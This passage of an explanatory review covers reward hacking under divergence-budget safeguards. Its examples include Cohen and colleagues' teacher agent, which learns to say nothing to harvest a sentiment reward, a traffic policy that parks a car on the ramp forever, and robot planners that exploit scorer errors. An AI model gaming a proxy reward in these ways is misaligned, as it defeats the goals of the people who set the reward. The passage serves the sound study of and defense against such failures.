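This effect is extremely weak. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the facts that reaching step $T$ is itself an event that has never happened before and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. After a million steps, for example, the next power of ten is $10^7$, which can be described with little more than the exponent 7. After a trillion steps, the exponent is 13. A million times as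 much data lengthens the event's description by about one bit, which adds less than a nat to the divergence caused by the switch.

A neural network probably wouldn't treat its ten-millionth step as a new situation. But Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving car developers still keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

### A teacher rewarded for a happy student

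Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The trained policy wrote the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as its reference. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

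The budget was 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode, and the policy network chose how much of the remainder to use on each token. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward after training than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher tends to get an empty reply from the student, which DistilBERT rates as neutral and which earns a reward of 0.5. Blank lines use few tokens, so the agents can collect this reward many times in an episode. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which let them fit in even more replies. The 10-nat budget was too small for that change, and those agents didn't always get an empty reply, but they used almost their whole budget to make empty replies more likely.

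Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a run of blank lines, Mixtral itself tended to continue the pattern, so staying silent required little further divergence. The policy in the proof also diverges mainly at the switch. But the network's design may have encouraged early divergence. At the start of training, it is set to target using one-sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token, which would use up half the budget within 11 tokens. Training could change that fraction.

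GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimized policy.

| Less optimized policy | More optimized policy | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral | 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent | 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

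By this judge's standard, training made the teacher worse overall, even with 10 nats. The win rates measure how often the trained teacher was worse, but not by how much.

Next, Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and retrained the agents with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token but didn't make the teacher behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

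A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the 20-nat budget can allow a change of pattern that would exceed the 10-nat budget.

### An idealized imitator and a weak agent

The experiment didn't measure how far the silent teacher's behavior was from that of real people, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, and conclude that the agent's divergence from the source of the data probably exceeds 10 nats.

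That estimate applies to a policy that is nearly always silent. If a policy were silent in only half its episodes, silence would have to be rarer than about one in two billion for the divergence to exceed 10 nats. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of documents, and blank worksheets or damaged transcripts could make empty dialogue more common in its output than in classrooms.

Cohen and colleagues say that they didn't test the premise that high-reward policies are simple. Silence is simple and probably optimal for this reward, but its optimality isn't what makes it simple. They observed an agent redirect an imitator into a simple pattern, which the imitator then continued with little added divergence. The failure was also mild, since the worst they say of the silent teacher is that it would probably seem condescending. The trained part of the policy was only a single layer on top of Mixtral's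 internal activations, so a stronger agent might have found a better exploit.

A different weakness of the theorem is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and infer that real imitators could become more exposed to the problem as they become more careful. Their argument is a reason for concern about future systems, but it doesn't measure how much probability any current model gives to a switch.

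On the online forum LessWrong, one reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that the safeguard works only until people want a system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results that they couldn't have produced. For example, someone might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken the same steps to find it. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this limitation, and expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible performance.

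A third reader compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it, and suggested also checking that a summary of the transcript looks normal. A summary of the silent lesson would look strange even though Mixtral assigns high probability to most of its tokens. The reader added that someone would have to test whether this check works in general.

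None of this implies that imitation alone is dangerous. An imitator that gives a disastrous behavior a tiny probability will rarely produce it, while an optimizer can make it common. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that a very capable imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different kind of imitator as the reference. This imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), asks the human demonstrator what to do when its models disagree.

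The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

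Suppose the top set contains two models, one that gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another that gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it takes the first 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 30%. If one model predicts a switch to maximizing reward and another assigns zero probability to the actions involved, the imitator never takes them. The ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two predictions, so it could still take those actions.

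The safety guarantee follows from taking the minimum. If the top set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A smaller probability in the denominator makes the log ratio larger, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{pessimistic imitator}) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{demonstrator}).$$

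Any policy within ten nats of this imitator is therefore also within ten nats of the demonstrator. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. This requires the collection to include the true model, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say is often unrealistic. The designers also have to guess $w$ to choose a small enough $\alpha$, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can give no general advice on this.

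They also prove that requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubed probability of asking at each step, added up over all time, has a finite expected total. In a toy example, an imitator recommended restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using 531,441 possible models of the human agent. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem guarantees only that the total of the cubes is below about $2\times10^{50}$, which gives almost no information about how often a real system would ask.

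Nobody has built this imitator on the scale of a language model. Tracking the weights of all possible programs is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. A small group of separately trained networks could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

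Disagreement over whether to ask for help would also be a problem. If the imitator asks for help 30% of the time at some step, a policy that always acts there adds at least 0.36 nats of divergence, and 28 such steps use up about ten nats. So the optimizer must also be able to ask for help. Even an imitator with a 10% chance of asking at each token would complete a 100-token reply without help about once in 38,000 attempts.

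### Later methods that abstain or defer

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a related method that does run on current models. It combines $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without needing to know which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give this output, divided by the average of all $k$. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and it declines to answer after $R$ rejections. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

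A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It declined 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt and none when allowed four.

Long text is much harder, because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same reply. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models may shrink exponentially with the length of the reply. They expect more agreement on yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers.

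*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the closeness constraint and makes the agent cautious in new situations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. When a simple event happens for the first time, programs that predict a permanent fall to $-L$ still have some weight, for the same reason that programs predicting a switch did in the earlier theorem. If $L$ is large enough, the expected reward drops below a threshold and a trusted mentor takes over.

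The optimizer is provably never the first to trigger an event that takes $K$ bits to describe, provided $L$ is at least a constant times $2^K$. Each additional bit doubles the required $L$, and the bound on how many times the agent defers for safety grows roughly in proportion to $L$. The mentors also explore at random times, less and less often, so that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the best mentor.

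This agent isn't computable either. It defers just as readily when the new event is good, so it may never reach results that the mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that it could build a successor without the same restraint. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a different approach to prove that an agent can earn high reward with a mentor's help even when some mistakes are permanent.

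### Imitators that are too confident

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks that imitate demonstrations can have the opposite fault. The networks they studied controlled simulated robots and predicted each action as a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance. When the task was to open a door with a robot hand, the variance was small near the demonstrations and almost zero elsewhere, where the network had no data and should have been least certain.

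This makes the KL penalty enormous. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats when its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 5,000 nats when $\sigma$ is 0.001. The gradient also grows as $1/\sigma^2$. A humanoid that stumbles into a pose missing from its motion capture data could therefore receive a huge penalty for departing from an arbitrary prediction of the next action.

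Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse policies. The safeguard kept the policies from improving as much as they could have, and no exploit was involved. Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers finite but still pulls the policy toward poor actions. Some theoretical work avoids the problem by assumption. For example, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes a minimum probability to control the KL divergence in its guarantees for cloned policies.

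To fix this, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. This weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, and the agents did much better on a range of locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. The weaker penalty helps when the reward is correct, but when the reward is flawed, it gives the optimizer the same opportunity to exploit the flaw that Cohen and colleagues describe.

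## Conditions under which a budget limits the loss

Whether a divergence budget limits the loss from a flawed proxy depends on what the divergence compares, how heavily it penalizes making rare behavior common, and how accurate the proxy is on the behavior the optimizer favors.

### Comparing visited states instead of actions

A KL penalty usually measures how far the trained policy's action probabilities are from the reference policy's in each situation the trained policy reaches. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, illustrates the weakness of this measure with a car on a highway beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy rewards a quick arrival. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn barely changes the action probabilities, but it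 can send the car over the edge.

Suppose a car trip along a cliff involves 1,000 steering decisions. The reference policy steers off the cliff once in a billion decisions, and the trained policy does so once in a thousand. The divergence is only 0.013 nats per decision, yet the trained policy drives off the cliff on 63% of its trips.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy makes this change visible. It gives the share of time that the policy spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$:

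$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. If we ignore the discount and count the rest of each trip after a crash, the trained car spends 37% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, while the reference spends about one two-millionth. The chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures is therefore at least 270,000.

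Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty on the average action divergence per step, there is an environment where a net loss is still possible. This holds for all common types of divergence and any scaling of the penalty. In their proof, a policy doubles its small chance, at each step, of moving from a good state to a bad one that it can never leave. If the episode is long enough, this barely changes the average divergence per step.

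Much of the problem therefore comes from averaging over steps. The total divergence of the car's decisions over a trip is 8.1 nats, which is much less reassuring than the per-step average of 0.013. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures cannot exceed the total divergence of the actions, so a small total budget limits the change in visited states. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two divergences are equal, because only one sequence of tokens can lead to any given text. They expect this to change as language models become agents that use tools and hold longer conversations.

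Even a total over actions also penalizes differences that don't matter. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The policy that goes to the sprinkler is closer to the reference than the best watering policy is when the distance is measured by actions, but the watering policy is closer when it is measured by occupancy, because it and the reference both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

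### What correlation with the true reward guarantees

The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* applies the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to occupancy measures. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Let $\hat G$ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

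$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. The policy must not do anything that the reference never does, since that would make $\chi^2$ infinite.

With a correlation of 0.6, the bound becomes $(\hat G - 0.8\sqrt{\chi^2})/0.6$. The proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if training achieves more than 80% of that maximum. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the best possible guarantee is an improvement of a third of a standard deviation.

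Designers can build the bound into training by maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda$ equal to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so an exact optimum can't have lower true reward than the reference. Training may still miss an available improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a policy could improve both rewards, but the bound never rises above zero.

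The correlation is computed only over the reference's behavior, so designers can estimate it by measuring the true objective on a sample of that behavior. If they can't, they can set $\lambda$ to the proxy's full standard deviation, the most cautious weight the theorem can give.

### Results in four environments

The traffic environment simulates an on-ramp where the policy controls some cars and the others behave like human drivers. The proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is the negative of the average commute time. Without a penalty, the policy learns to stop one of its cars on the ramp forever. Traffic on the highway then moves faster, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

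In another environment, the policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy omits the rules' political cost. In a third, the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts more weight on the cost of the insulin than on the patients' health. The reference for the driving environment is a network that imitates a standard model of human driving. For the pandemic it is a mixture of hand-written and real government policies, and for diabetes it is a standard insulin controller.

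To compare occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator like AMP's on states and actions. It estimates the log of the ratio between the two measures. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
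|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty caused a net loss in every case, and a very large one in traffic. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it pushes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on actions produced no improvement there, while the occupancy penalty produced 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

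For these results, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight for each method. A designer without access to the true reward could easily choose a bad weight. In traffic, dividing the best chi-squared weight by four reduced the median from −1.15 to −54.35.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for the cautious weight, which requires no knowledge of the correlation. They tested two versions of the occupancy penalty, one that compares states and actions and one that compares only states. Across the four environments, six of the eight combinations beat the reference. The worse of the two exceptions was insulin with states and actions, at −113.3. Exact optimization would rule out such a loss, so the cause is probably imperfect training or an inaccurate estimate of the divergence. To keep training stable, they had to clip the discriminator's contribution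 to the reward, which limits the penalty on the states that are rarest under the reference.

### Heavy tails and poor references

Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL budget is still a weak constraint when it compares occupancy measures. The two-bin calculation is the same for states as for episodes, so a policy within a small budget can still make a rare state common. Heavy-tailed rewards also still allow a huge proxy gain with almost no divergence.

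Replacing KL with chi-squared helps only if the reward has finite variance under the reference. The $1/t^2$ tail from the earlier example just fails this condition, so no chi-squared budget bounds the gain. Clipping the reward bounds it under either divergence. An occupancy penalty also doesn't correct errors in the reference itself. If the reference is an imitator that does things people never do, the penalty counts those things as normal behavior. Pessimistic imitation addresses this problem.

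A divergence budget also limits how much a policy can improve on a poor reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the gain in true reward is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the standard deviation of true reward under the reference. If the reference behaves excellently only once in a million episodes, a chi-squared budget of 1 allows excellent behavior in 0.1% of episodes, the same limit as for an equally rare exploit. In the pandemic environment, training on the true reward did far better than the reference, but training with the occupancy penalty achieved only a sixth of that improvement.

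Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues encountered this limitation in the same four environments, using the best of the divergences that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. They conclude that every divergence-based method they tried failed because their reference policies, several of which imitated only a few demonstrations, did not perform well enough.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

For language models, where comparing states adds nothing, the choice of divergence matters more. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) conclude that much of the overoptimization seen with limited preference data comes from current methods using the data badly, not from the shortage of data itself. They propose *chi-squared preference optimization*, or χPO.

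χPO changes one line of DPO. Let $z$ be the ratio of a reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. DPO takes the implied reward to be $\beta \ln z$, while χPO uses $\beta(z + \ln z)$. This corresponds to a penalty that adds chi-squared to KL. The KL part ensures that every reply keeps some probability, without which the implied reward could not be recovered from the policy. Its weight can be very small without affecting the guarantee.

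The extra $z$ matters most for replies that become much more common. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Some reply has a ratio of at most 1, so its value of $z + \ln z$ is at most 1. No other reply's value can be higher by more than $1/\beta$, so no reply can become more than $1 + 1/\beta$ times as common. The optimal policy under KL alone allows a ratio of up to $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is 21 for χPO and 485 million for KL alone. χPO's optimal policy therefore caps the ratio, as a quantilizer does.

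The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two methods equally strict, so a fair comparison has to tune each one. Consider a reference that gives three kinds of reply:

- ordinary replies, with a true reward of 0
- good replies, with a true reward of 0.1, which make up 10% of the total
- a worthless reply that occurs once in 100,000 times and that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1.

Both the KL penalty and χPO's penalty can keep the worthless reply just below 1% of all replies. With KL, this takes a $\beta$ of about 0.145, and good replies rise only from 10% to 18%. With χPO's penalty, it takes a $\beta$ of about 0.001, and good replies rise to 99%. A weaker KL penalty would favor good replies more, but the worthless reply would make up most of the output long before good replies reached 99%.

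Huang and colleagues give an example in which every choice of $\beta$ leaves DPO either prone to overoptimization or far too conservative.

### Coverage and its guarantee

The formal guarantee for χPO depends on *coverage*, which measures how well data from the reference represent another policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $\pi$, which equals $1+\chi^2$. It is 1 for the reference and grows as the policy puts more probability on replies that the reference rarely gives, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

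Suppose people have compared $n$ pairs of replies drawn from the reference. With high probability, and with a suitable $\beta$, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi^\star$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C^{\pi^\star}$ is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the range of implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training can choose from, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the comparison policy is the reference, the coefficient is 1, so with enough data χPO can't do much worse than the reference. If $\beta$ doesn't depend on the comparison policy, the guarantee covers all comparison policies at once, but $C^{\pi^\star}$ moves outside the square root.

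The guarantee works because chi-squared measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference to another policy. If the model's root-mean-square error on the reference's replies is 0.1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on another policy's replies to $0.1\sqrt{C^\pi}$, where $C^\pi$ is that policy's coverage coefficient. Penalizing chi-squared therefore penalizes uncertainty about the reward. A small KL doesn't limit the error in this way, because a policy within one nat of the reference can still have a very large coverage coefficient.

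The corresponding bounds for DPO and ordinary KL-penalized training depend on the worst coverage among the policies that training might choose. One badly covered policy with a falsely high score can ruin the result, even if an excellent, well-covered policy is available. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an imitation term to DPO, a popular remedy, doesn't give the stronger guarantee in general.

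The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can match this guarantee for more general preferences. The guarantee is useful for showing how the loss depends on coverage, but it is little help in estimating how much data a real model needs. With one billion 16-bit parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ can be as large as 11 billion, so the bound would rule nothing out without at least that many comparisons.

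Chi-squared penalties have performed modestly better than KL penalties in experiments. In the importance-sampling study discussed above, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization at a weak setting. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two divergences by training a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot against a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. The reference scored 16.37, and the median score was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty.

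The difference in reliability was larger. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's replies with the reference's. The five chi-squared runs each won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the KL runs won between 12% and 54%, so at least one KL run had collapsed at the weight that gave KL its best median. Chi-squared was also easier to tune, since five of its nine tested weights gave a better median than the reference, compared with two of nine for KL.

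### Low training error and large losses

Both guarantees require a reward that is accurate on the reference's own behavior, which ordinary training can provide. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\epsilon$. For example, an error of 1% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.99.

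A low average error doesn't by itself prevent a large loss. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates one worthless reply by 100 standard deviations, and the reference policy gives that reply one time in a million. The mean squared error is $100^2/1{,}000{,}000$, or 1% of the variance. A policy that always gives that reply gets a very high proxy score even though all its replies are worthless.

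Suppose a proxy overrates one reply by 100 standard deviations, and the reference policy gives that reply once in a million samples. With a KL budget of one nat, the trained policy can give the reply 9.5% of the time, for a false gain of 9.5 standard deviations. A chi-squared budget of 1 limits the false gain to 0.1 standard deviations. Testing the proxy on new samples from the reference would be unlikely to catch the error, because even 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including the reply.

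### Planning around a cloned policy

Bakshi and Bose measured this problem in simulated robots. At each time step, their planner starts from the actions that a cloned policy would take and adds random noise to make 256 plans of 20 steps each. A learned scorer rates the plans, and the planner executes the first action of their weighted average. Each plan's weight is proportional to $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$, where $\hat J$ is its rating. These weights maximize a KL-penalized objective, with the temperature $\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$. A lower temperature makes the planner optimize the ratings more strongly, because it concentrates the weight on the highest-rated plans.

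The planner predicts the results of its actions with the true simulator, so inaccurate predictions can't explain a failure. Two of the five main tasks use simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the other three use a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For the walkers, the scorers learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. For the arm, the cloned policy learned from ten scripted demonstrations, and the comparisons came either from a simulated labeler or from Bakshi and Bose, who judged pairs of clips without knowing which was better.

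The table gives the average true return, with the arm's number of successful runs in parentheses. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3 and hard search 0.01. The perfect scorer rates plans by their true return.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
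| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |

Hard search against a learned scorer caused a net loss in every row. In the worst case, which used human labels, the return fell by 76% and the drawer never opened. Hopper is a partial exception, since even the perfect scorer did worse there than the cloned policy. That scorer covered only the next 20 steps, and the plans it rated highest often made the robot fall later.

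In the window task, by contrast, hard search against learned scorers raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Searching against a learned reward is therefore not always harmful, even when most of the states the robot visits are missing from the labeled data.

The same failures appeared without the true simulator. When the planner used learned dynamics, hard search reduced the drawer return from 842 to 650. A scorer given only camera images ranked new pairs almost as well as the ordinary scorer, but hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

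### Why accurate human labels failed

The human-label scorer had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons of any scorer Bakshi and Bose trained, at 0.97. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, but it turned out to matter that the person couldn't decide 55 of the 300 pairs.

When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same after they removed 55 random pairs. But when they kept only the pairs that the person had decided, in their true order, the drawer never opened. The planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so its choice depends on the order of exactly those pairs that people find hard to judge. In one recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

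Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how well a scorer ranks the plans that the planner considers. On the drawer task, the scorer with 500 simulated labels had an accuracy of 0.88, but its ratings of the planner's proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.08 per step on the labeled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

Performance also got worse in two ways. On the drawer with simulated labels, the scorer's estimate of the robot's behavior rose while the true return fell, because the planner had found states that the scorer overrated. With human labels and on the plate task, the estimate fell too. Bakshi and Bose suggest that in these cases the planner was choosing plans whose high ratings were partly luck and didn't last when it planned again.

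### True return against distance

Bakshi and Bose plotted the true return against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights on all 256 plans. Within each task, the results lay near a single curve of the form $ad - bd^2$, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$.

For the two walkers, the return peaked at a $d$ of about 1.2 and 1.0 (roughly 1.4 and 1.0 nats). On the window task, the return kept rising. On the drawer and plate tasks, with 500 labels, it fell from the start, so no amount of search was safe. These distances are for a single planning step, and the robot replans at every step, so they aren't comparable to a budget for a whole episode.

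More labels helped on the drawer task, where the initial slope $a$ grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and became positive at about 1,200. On the plate task, the slope was still negative with 2,000 labels. The slope depends on how well the scorer ranks the planner's proposals, and a formula based on that correlation predicted it to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings.

Bakshi and Bose also tested weights from a chi-squared penalty in place of the exponential ones. The curves show similar true returns for both at the same distance, so the chi-squared weights helped mainly by moving the planner less. With human labels on the drawer, hard search with chi-squared weights still failed in all ten runs. The two penalties may have performed similarly because every plan in the sample starts with the same weight, 1/256, so none is rare enough for them to treat very differently. χPO's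 advantage, by contrast, came from replies that the reference almost never gives.

Best-of-$n$ also lowered returns within a small divergence when the verifier had few labels. In one test, a verifier with 500 labels chose among $n$ noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action. At $n = 4$, where the divergence is at most 0.64 nats per choice, the plate return was already lower than with a single noisy action. At $n = 16$, the drawer return was 530, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 labels, choosing among candidates helped at every $n$.

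### When not to search

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives a rule for when to search at all. Let $\sigma_{\hat J}$ be the spread of the scorer's ratings across the planner's proposals and $\sigma_e$ the spread of its errors. Shifting weight toward some plans can raise the average rating by at most $\sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and errors can account for up to $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of the rise. The gain that the planner can guarantee is therefore at most

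$$(\sigma_{\hat J} - \sigma_e)\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

If the errors vary at least as much as the ratings, the planner can never guarantee a gain, and the only safe choice is to weight all plans equally. Bakshi and Bose call this the no-search threshold. Comparisons determine ratings only up to scale. With the best-fitting scale, the planner can guarantee a gain exactly when the scorer's ratings correlate positively with true returns across the proposals.

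Below the threshold, the best worst-case guarantee comes from chi-squared weights at the temperature where $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sigma_e$. Searching harder than this lowers the guarantee. The planner can check from its own weights whether the equality holds.

When Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true error spread, it didn't lose at any of 2,042 test states. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state in each setting. A robot that plans hundreds of times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

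The guarantee covers only the choice among plans within the 20-step horizon, so a loss over the whole episode is possible even if the guarantee holds at every step. On the plate task, hard search chose plans that were better than average within the horizon, and the loss came from what happened beyond it.

### Calibrating on the planner's own proposals

In practice, nobody knows the true error spread. A common estimate is the disagreement among several scorers trained on the same labels, but on these tasks it was up to 2.8 times too small, because the scorers shared mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead have someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If $c$ is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way, they estimate the correlation as

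$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

and the error spread as $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the ratings. Agreement on 75 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71 and an error spread that is 71% of the ratings' spread. Agreement on 50 or fewer gives a correlation of zero or less, and the planner then stops searching.

The table compares this calibrated rule with the cloned policy and with equal weights, which are equivalent to doing no search. The ranking of the 100 pairs here used true returns.

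| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Equal weights | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 852 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 1,051 | 959 |

On the drawer and plate tasks, the rule succeeded in all 150 runs and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. With human labels, it always selected no search. These results are much better than those of hard search, but in four of the five rows the robot would still have done better by following the cloned policy. Part of this loss comes from the noise the planner adds to its proposals, which lowers the return even without search. The rule also misses some of the gain on the window task, where harder search helps.

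Calibration is less reliable when people do the ranking. When the person whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, it opened in all 10. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties. Ignoring ties leaves only the easy pairs, which makes the scorer look more accurate than it is. After a correction for this, the drawer also opened in all 10 runs with the first person's rankings. But no correction can reveal a bias that the scorer and the person checking it share.

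### Labels where the optimizer goes

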